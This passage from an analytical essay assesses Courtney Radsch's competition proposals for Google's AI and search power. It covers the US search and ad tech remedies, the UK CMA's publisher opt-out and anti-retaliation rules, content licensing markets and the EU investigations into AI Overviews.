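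The court instead made Google share some of its data. Unlike deletion, sharing gives competitors data they can use and doesn't take a working product away from the public. But Google keeps everything it has learned from the data, so sharing can narrow its lead without removing it. For search, that seems a reasonable compromise. For AI, the case for deletion would depend on evidence that the logs gave Google's models a large and lasting advantage, which neither the Center's list of requests nor Radsch's later paper provides.

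### Google's AI advantage

In her 2026 paper, Radsch wrote that the remedies "did not consider the impact of Google's illegal search dominance" on its position in AI. A coalition that included Open Markets had already made a similar charge in the American Economic Liberties Project's *States Must Appeal Judge Mehta's Feckless Remedies Decision in Google Search Case*. The coalition said the court had ignored Google's efforts to capture AI in the same way as search, and cited Gemini's integration into Chrome and a deal for Gemini to power Apple's Siri.

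Taken literally, the charge is wrong. Mehta wrote that the hearing was as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about competition between search engines. No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did. His order bans exclusive contracts for the Gemini app, and he rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify for Google's search data. In a footnote, he said he would consider how Google's search data affects its AI models when deciding what data Google must share. He later rejected Google's attempt to loosen the terms for distributing its AI products, calling it a "semantic head fake", according to MLex's *Google's 'relaxed' AI remedy proposal rejected by US judge*. Google can still make a deal with Apple over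 Siri, but it can't require Apple to use only Gemini.

Part of Radsch's criticism still holds, however. The order's main terms govern how Google distributes its products and what it gives to rivals, but none of them stops Google from using search data to improve its own models or from building Gemini into Chrome. In its brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) had justified requiring advance notice of acquisitions by citing "Google's advantage in GenAI due to search", but Mehta found the requirement unrelated to the violation. In Radsch's framework, rivals get some of Google's data, while Google keeps its feedback loop and most of its control over who can use the data. Radsch makes this narrower and more persuasive point later in the paper.

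The figures before the court also made a stronger order hard to justify. OpenAI estimated its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million. Mehta concluded that generative AI was highly competitive, and he would have struggled to find from those numbers that Google's search monopoly had already given the company control of chatbots.

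Search itself supports Radsch's argument better. Mehta found that AI Overviews had potentially strengthened Google's position, because US search queries rose by 1.5% to 2% after Google introduced them. Microsoft's Bing had added AI without, to his knowledge, gaining market share, and no new distributor had made it the default. Neeva, a search start-up that used AI, had closed because it couldn't reach enough users. Mehta didn't rely on AI competition when he refused to order the sale of Chrome, and he didn't think such competition had yet fixed the search market.

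### The advertising case and the appeals

Google lost a second monopoly case in April 2025, when a federal court in Virginia ruled against it over advertising technology, the software that websites and advertisers use to buy and sell ads. In August, the Center, Public Knowledge and Rebuild Local News asked the Justice Department for tougher remedies. They wanted it to break up the business and seek restitution for news publishers that had lost revenue, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Letter to DOJ*.

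The case for a sale looked stronger in the ad tech case than it had for Chrome, because the court had found that Google illegally tied its ad exchange to the tool publishers use to manage their advertising space. Owning both products was therefore closely connected to the offence. But in 2026 the judge refused a breakup and ordered Google to open up its technology instead. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* says the Justice Department may still appeal. US enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports. Judges in the coming Amazon and Apple trials might decide differently, but courts have so far refused Radsch's preferred remedy even where enforcers proved a monopoly.

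Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position through "competition on the merits" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want to keep the finding but stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The states warn that Google can otherwise use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy the next set of defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. If the enforcers win on this point, Google will lose its most effective way to secure defaults on other companies' devices, but it will still own Chrome.

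## Writing rules on interoperability, equal treatment and publishers' consent

Lawmakers and regulators can still restrict a dominant company that courts have declined to break up, such as Google. Radsch doesn't want them to wait for a breakup. When The Capitol Forum asked her in May 2026 whether a fair market for content was possible before the largest companies were broken up, she said governments had to do several things at once. Some of the rules she wants would govern the supply of computing power, models and data. Others would give publishers a say over how AI companies use their work, and the UK has already adopted part of what she asked for.

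### Cloud computing, models and data

In their 2025 brief, Radsch, von Thun and Nie called on governments to regulate cloud computing as a public utility. The Open Markets Institute describes this as fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access, so that cloud companies can't use their control of computing power to favour their own AI services. The rule would mainly bind Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google would breach it if, say, it made a start-up wait six months for chips that its own laboratory got in one month, or charged the start-up more than a developer in which it had invested. Each customer sees only its own terms, so a regulator would need the companies' prices and their records of who got which chips and when.

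Governments designed utility rules for services such as water supply, where one network serves everyone and the technology changes slowly. Cloud computing has several large suppliers as well as newer ones such as CoreWeave, and regulating their profits might discourage them from building data centres. The brief partly avoids this objection by asking for equal access rather than a cap on prices. But under strict equal treatment, a cloud company would have to offer its AI partners' current discounts to every developer or to none, and it would probably choose none. A narrower rule could allow discounts for large orders as long as any customer could get them on the same terms.

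The brief also calls for interoperability between foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. A modest version would require a common interface, so that a business could change models without rewriting its software. A more demanding version would let people take their chat history and saved preferences to a rival. This would do more to weaken the feedback loops Radsch worries about, because people could leave without starting again. Under either version, customers would notice a breach quickly, since the switch or transfer would fail. In July 2026 the EU ordered interoperability at a different layer, telling Google to open Android to rival AI services and to share search data, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026).

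Radsch's proposed limit on using data across services follows most directly from her theory of layered data power, and it would be the hardest of these rules to enforce. Under it, Google could use the log of the kettle question to improve search but not to train Gemini. Nobody outside the company would see a breach, so a regulator would have to inspect training records. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data from different services, but it doesn't cover logs that no longer identify anyone. Radsch objects that newer regimes such as the UK's tend to list services without examining how data moves between them. But a strict limit would make some products worse, because a model that can't learn from search logs may give poorer answers.

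Radsch would also ban exclusive arrangements by the largest companies. Her model is the EU's category of very large online platforms, which covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. She would consider extending the ban to other companies above a certain size. A regulator could prove a breach from the contract if the parties had to disclose it. She says exclusive content deals are very rare, so the ban would mostly prevent future ones. It wouldn't cover the cloud ties and secret terms that she calls functional exclusivity.

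Similar size thresholds would exempt small AI companies from the duties Radsch wants for large ones. She fears that expensive licensing rules could entrench "the power of big AI", but she didn't propose a number for the threshold. A threshold based on user numbers would work for chatbots and search engines but would miss Nvidia, which has few customers and enormous power over them, so the threshold would have to differ between layers of the supply chain.

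### Why publishers can't refuse Google

To appear in Google's results, a publisher has to let Google's crawler copy its pages. Google uses the same copies for AI Overviews and for AI Mode, a conversational form of search that returns a single written answer.

Suppose a magazine's website gets 1,000,000 visits a month, 400,000 of them from search engines. If Google supplies 85% of those, roughly the share Radsch gives for it, the magazine could lose 340,000 visits by blocking Google's crawler. If it allows the crawler and AI Overviews take away a quarter of the clicks from Google, it loses 85,000. The magazine would do better to allow the crawler even if AI Overviews took nine clicks in ten, so Google can use the pages without paying for them.

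Singh and Morton (2025) argue in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* that it is anticompetitive to make a publisher's place in the search index conditional on allowing AI use of its content. They treat this as monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer over its suppliers.

Google has widened publishers' controls in stages. France's competition authority found in March 2024 that publishers who wanted to keep their work out of Google's AI service had once had to block all crawling by Google, including for Search and Google News (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025, English text). Google later introduced Google-Extended, a setting that covers AI products outside search, such as the Gemini app. The setting already works worldwide, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, but it doesn't cover AI Overviews. Publishers could keep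 their text out of AI Overviews by telling Google not to show previews, but then their ordinary search links lost previews too. In June 2026 Google announced a separate opt-out for AI features in search.

Radsch sees a precedent in Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP), a format for fast-loading mobile pages that Google began to promote in 2015. The Open Markets Institute's *Letter to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) describes AMP as a case of product tying that gave Google data its rivals didn't have, while publishers that refused the format risked obscurity in search. The institute based this on an article about the ruling against Google and its consequences, which Radsch wrote with her colleague Karina Montoya for the competition law journal *Concurrences* (Open Markets Institute, *The Google Search Decision*, 2025). Drawing on the AMP case, the institute proposed forbidding Google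 to discriminate against publishers and users that reject its standards. AMP is a good comparison for the pressure on publishers, but it still took readers to the publisher's article, whereas an AI Overview can replace the visit.

The institute's letter also cites the article for Radsch's second remedy, opt-in consent to AI crawling, which would require Google to ask publishers first. With an opt-out, every publisher has to find the setting, apply it and check that it works, which is hard for a local newspaper without technical staff. Schiffrin, Radsch and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the Digital Markets Authority*, add that requiring opt-in consent would encourage tools for tracing where data came from. They also want a ban on retaliation, and point out that Google was ready to block news from search in California and other places where governments wanted to make it negotiate with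 publishers. This is evidence of how Google responds to legislation, but not of how it treats a single publisher that opts out.

Judge Mehta rejected both remedies in the US search case. He refused even an opt-out and found the proposed ban on retaliation too vague. AdExchanger's *Judge Mehta’s Remedies For Google’s Search Monopoly Won’t Cure What Ails Publishers* reported that most publishers were "sorely disappointed" with his decision as a whole. Radsch complained to The Capitol Forum that Mehta hadn't treated Google's crawler as part of the same problem. But the enforcers had proved a case about default contracts, and he had to fit the remedy to that. A regulator that could write rules without first proving an offence was better placed to help publishers.

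### What the UK ordered

The UK's CMA has such a power. Under a 2024 law, it can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose conduct requirements on it. It designated Google in October 2025 for general search, where Google handles more than 90% of UK queries. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 3 June 2026, sets out the first of these requirements:

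- Publishers can withhold content collected for search from both training and grounding (the use of fetched documents in an answer, as in RAG). This applies to AI features in search and to Google's other AI products.
- Google may not get around that choice by obtaining the same content elsewhere.
- Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly, and must tell publishers how people engage with their content in AI features.
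- Google may not push a publisher down in ordinary search results, or disadvantage it there in other ways, for opting out.

Most of this took effect on 3 December 2026. The right to withhold individual pages from grounding in search follows on 3 March 2027. Radsch (2026) wrote in *UK Regulator Staunches Google’s AI Content Grab* that Google would have nine months from December to comply, but the nine months run from June and apply only to those page-level controls. Her worry about evidence is better founded. Google reports on its compliance every six months, so it may take until late 2027 to learn whether the rule works.

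Radsch says her Center helped make publisher protections an early priority, and she called the ban on retaliation one of its key demands. It is hard to tell how much the Center influenced the CMA, since the BBC, the Financial Times and many others also responded to the consultation. By the time of the joint submission in July 2025, the CMA had already put publisher controls in its first group of measures. The submission asked the CMA to move fair payment terms into that group too, but the CMA did not do so, and it did not adopt the opt-in either.

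The wording on retaliation partly answers Mehta's complaint about vagueness, because it specifies a comparison that a regulator can check, between the rankings of pages from a publisher that opted out and similar pages from one that didn't. But rankings change all the time for other reasons, so the CMA would need Google's internal data to prove a breach. The ban also covers only ordinary results, so it protects publishers less as AI takes up more of the results page. Google announced in May 2026 that it would combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in one AI search.

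Even a publisher that trusts the ban may be afraid to opt out. If the magazine withholds its page on limescale, Google can still answer the question from other websites and place that answer above the magazine's link. The magazine then loses its credit in the AI Overview without getting its readers back. An opt-in has the same weakness, because each publisher would fear staying out while its competitors joined. Publishers could avoid this only by refusing together, so collective bargaining matters more to Radsch's case than the choice between opt-in and opt-out.

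Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that Google's control covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and that Chris Dicker of Candr Media Group fears Google will add Discover to it. Many publishers depend on Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, for traffic. The CMA said in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, that it hadn't yet seen a convincing case for finer controls. It also considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, but chose controls instead.

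Other critics think the CMA went too far. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) told it that search had changed markedly since the CMA studied the market in 2020. Open Markets had argued that AI was a complement to Google's search business, and compared ChatGPT's 180.5 million monthly users with Google's 85.5 billion monthly visits. This comparison is poor because one user can make hundreds of visits. Schiffrin, Radsch and their colleagues were more careful, accepting that AI search raises the question of how long Google's monopoly will last. A better reply to ICLE is that the rule depends on Google's position in search. The rule expires with Google's designation in October 2030 unless the CMA extends it, and the CMA can revoke it sooner. A law that treated every large chatbot as a dominant platform would be harder to defend, because a company can have many users in a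 market where rivals still overtake each other.

The Consumer Choice Center's *CCC responds to CMA’s proposed Conduct Requirement on Google’s general search services* warns that prescriptive duties could reduce innovation and raise costs for consumers. The costs of this rule look modest, because Google was developing an opt-out before the CMA decided.

*Google opt outs*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. The more publishers withhold their work, the more an AI answer relies on a biased sample, and readers can't see what is missing. An opt-in would make this worse because it would exclude every site that never replied to Google. Google could fill the most important gaps by paying for content, but probably not those left by thousands of small sites.

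### The market for licences

A publisher's right to refuse is worth more if someone will pay for permission. Radsch and Montoya examined the market for that permission in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a 2026 study based on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, they found that the market has three layers. A few large publishers have direct deals with AI companies. Others sell access through intermediaries, which include start-ups such as TollBit and ProRata and, increasingly, Cloudflare and Microsoft. Most publishers and creators, including much of the local and non-English press, get nothing.

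Direct deals haven't protected publishers' traffic. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch writes that publishers with deals used to get many more clicks from AI products than those without. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) attributes the comparison to data from TollBit, which sells services to publishers and so has an interest in showing that deals alone aren't enough. The study also reports that the share of AI bots bypassing voluntary access restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months.

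Radsch calls the publishers' position a double bind, because the companies that reduce their traffic increasingly run the marketplaces meant to replace the lost income. She also worries about the fees intermediaries charge. Teddy Downey, who interviewed her for The Capitol Forum, put their cut at 30% to 50%. Radsch gave a wider range, saying that TollBit charges publishers nothing and ProRata takes 50%, and compared 30% to what app stores charge. ProRata runs its own answer engine and plans to share advertising revenue from it, so its 50% isn't directly comparable with a commission on a licence.

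In the interview, Radsch said that Google once crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher and now crawls 13 to 16. She put the ratio at 369 for Perplexity and as high as 73,000 for Anthropic. She named no source for these figures, and they don't measure lost traffic. A company that copies an archive to train a model will have a huge ratio even if its chatbot never takes a reader away from those pages. The ratios do show that the old exchange of content for visitors has broken down, which fits Radsch's view that publishers shouldn't price their work by lost referrals.

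The study's main recommendation is a statutory licence, under which AI companies pay for the content they use on terms set by law. It also recommends collective bargaining, disclosure of deal terms, technology that identifies bots and traces an answer to its sources, and payment rules that include local and independent media. A statutory licence normally lets a company use a work without asking, which conflicts somewhat with opt-in consent. Radsch resolves this by requiring explicit consent only until the licence exists. After that, publishers could leave the scheme to make their own deals.

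A statutory licence could also help competition between AI companies. In ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, Kristelia García argues that compulsory licences would open data to start-ups that can't afford the deals large companies make. But Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* warns that publishers who live on licence fees from Google may come to depend on it even more, and still wouldn't get their readers back.

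Licensing also needs a way to keep out companies that don't pay. Radsch and Longman argue that Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers could provide one if governments regulate it properly. Otherwise publishers might only exchange one gatekeeper for another.

### The EU investigation and the limits of European action

In March 2024, the Center commented on generative AI to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The authority's consultation led to its *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024) that June. Open Markets also joined other groups in a letter supporting the European Commission's case against Google's advertising technology.

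The Commission opened a formal investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in December 2025. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* says it is examining whether Google uses publishers' content without paying fairly for it and without letting them refuse and still appear in search. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out and what would influence their decision. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that their answers could determine the outcome. If few publishers dare to use the opt-out, the Commission will have a good reason to ask Google for more.

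The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publishing groups sent the Commission a complaint with evidence gathered since AI Overviews launched in France in July. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the publishers' public statement gives no traffic figures. The investigation could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French press association had also asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews. In the UK, the CMA has told Parliament that it is ready to work on payment if its rule doesn't secure a fair exchange.

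Both authorities have acted faster on equal treatment in search rankings. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google ranked its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than other companies', which the Digital Markets Act forbids. The EU had already fined Google more than €10 billion over nearly two decades, which supports Radsch's view that conduct rules are "important but insufficient".

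The Knight Georgetown Institute makes a related criticism of the UK rules, which address the effects of Google's power but not the default agreements behind it. Open Markets had asked the CMA in 2025 to consider a sale of Chrome and Android, but by May 2026 Radsch thought structural measures would most likely have to come from the United States because they would be very hard to enforce in Europe. Her view is realistic for companies with their headquarters and most of their assets in America, but US courts have refused every such breakup so far, so publishers have to rely on European conduct rules for now.

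Radsch also fears that Europe will weaken those rules under US pressure. She told The Capitol Forum that the mere threat of trade retaliation had led the EU to reopen its data protection law and consider revising its rules for online platforms. But two months later the Commission ordered Google to open Android and share search data, and a week after that it ruled against Google's search rankings.
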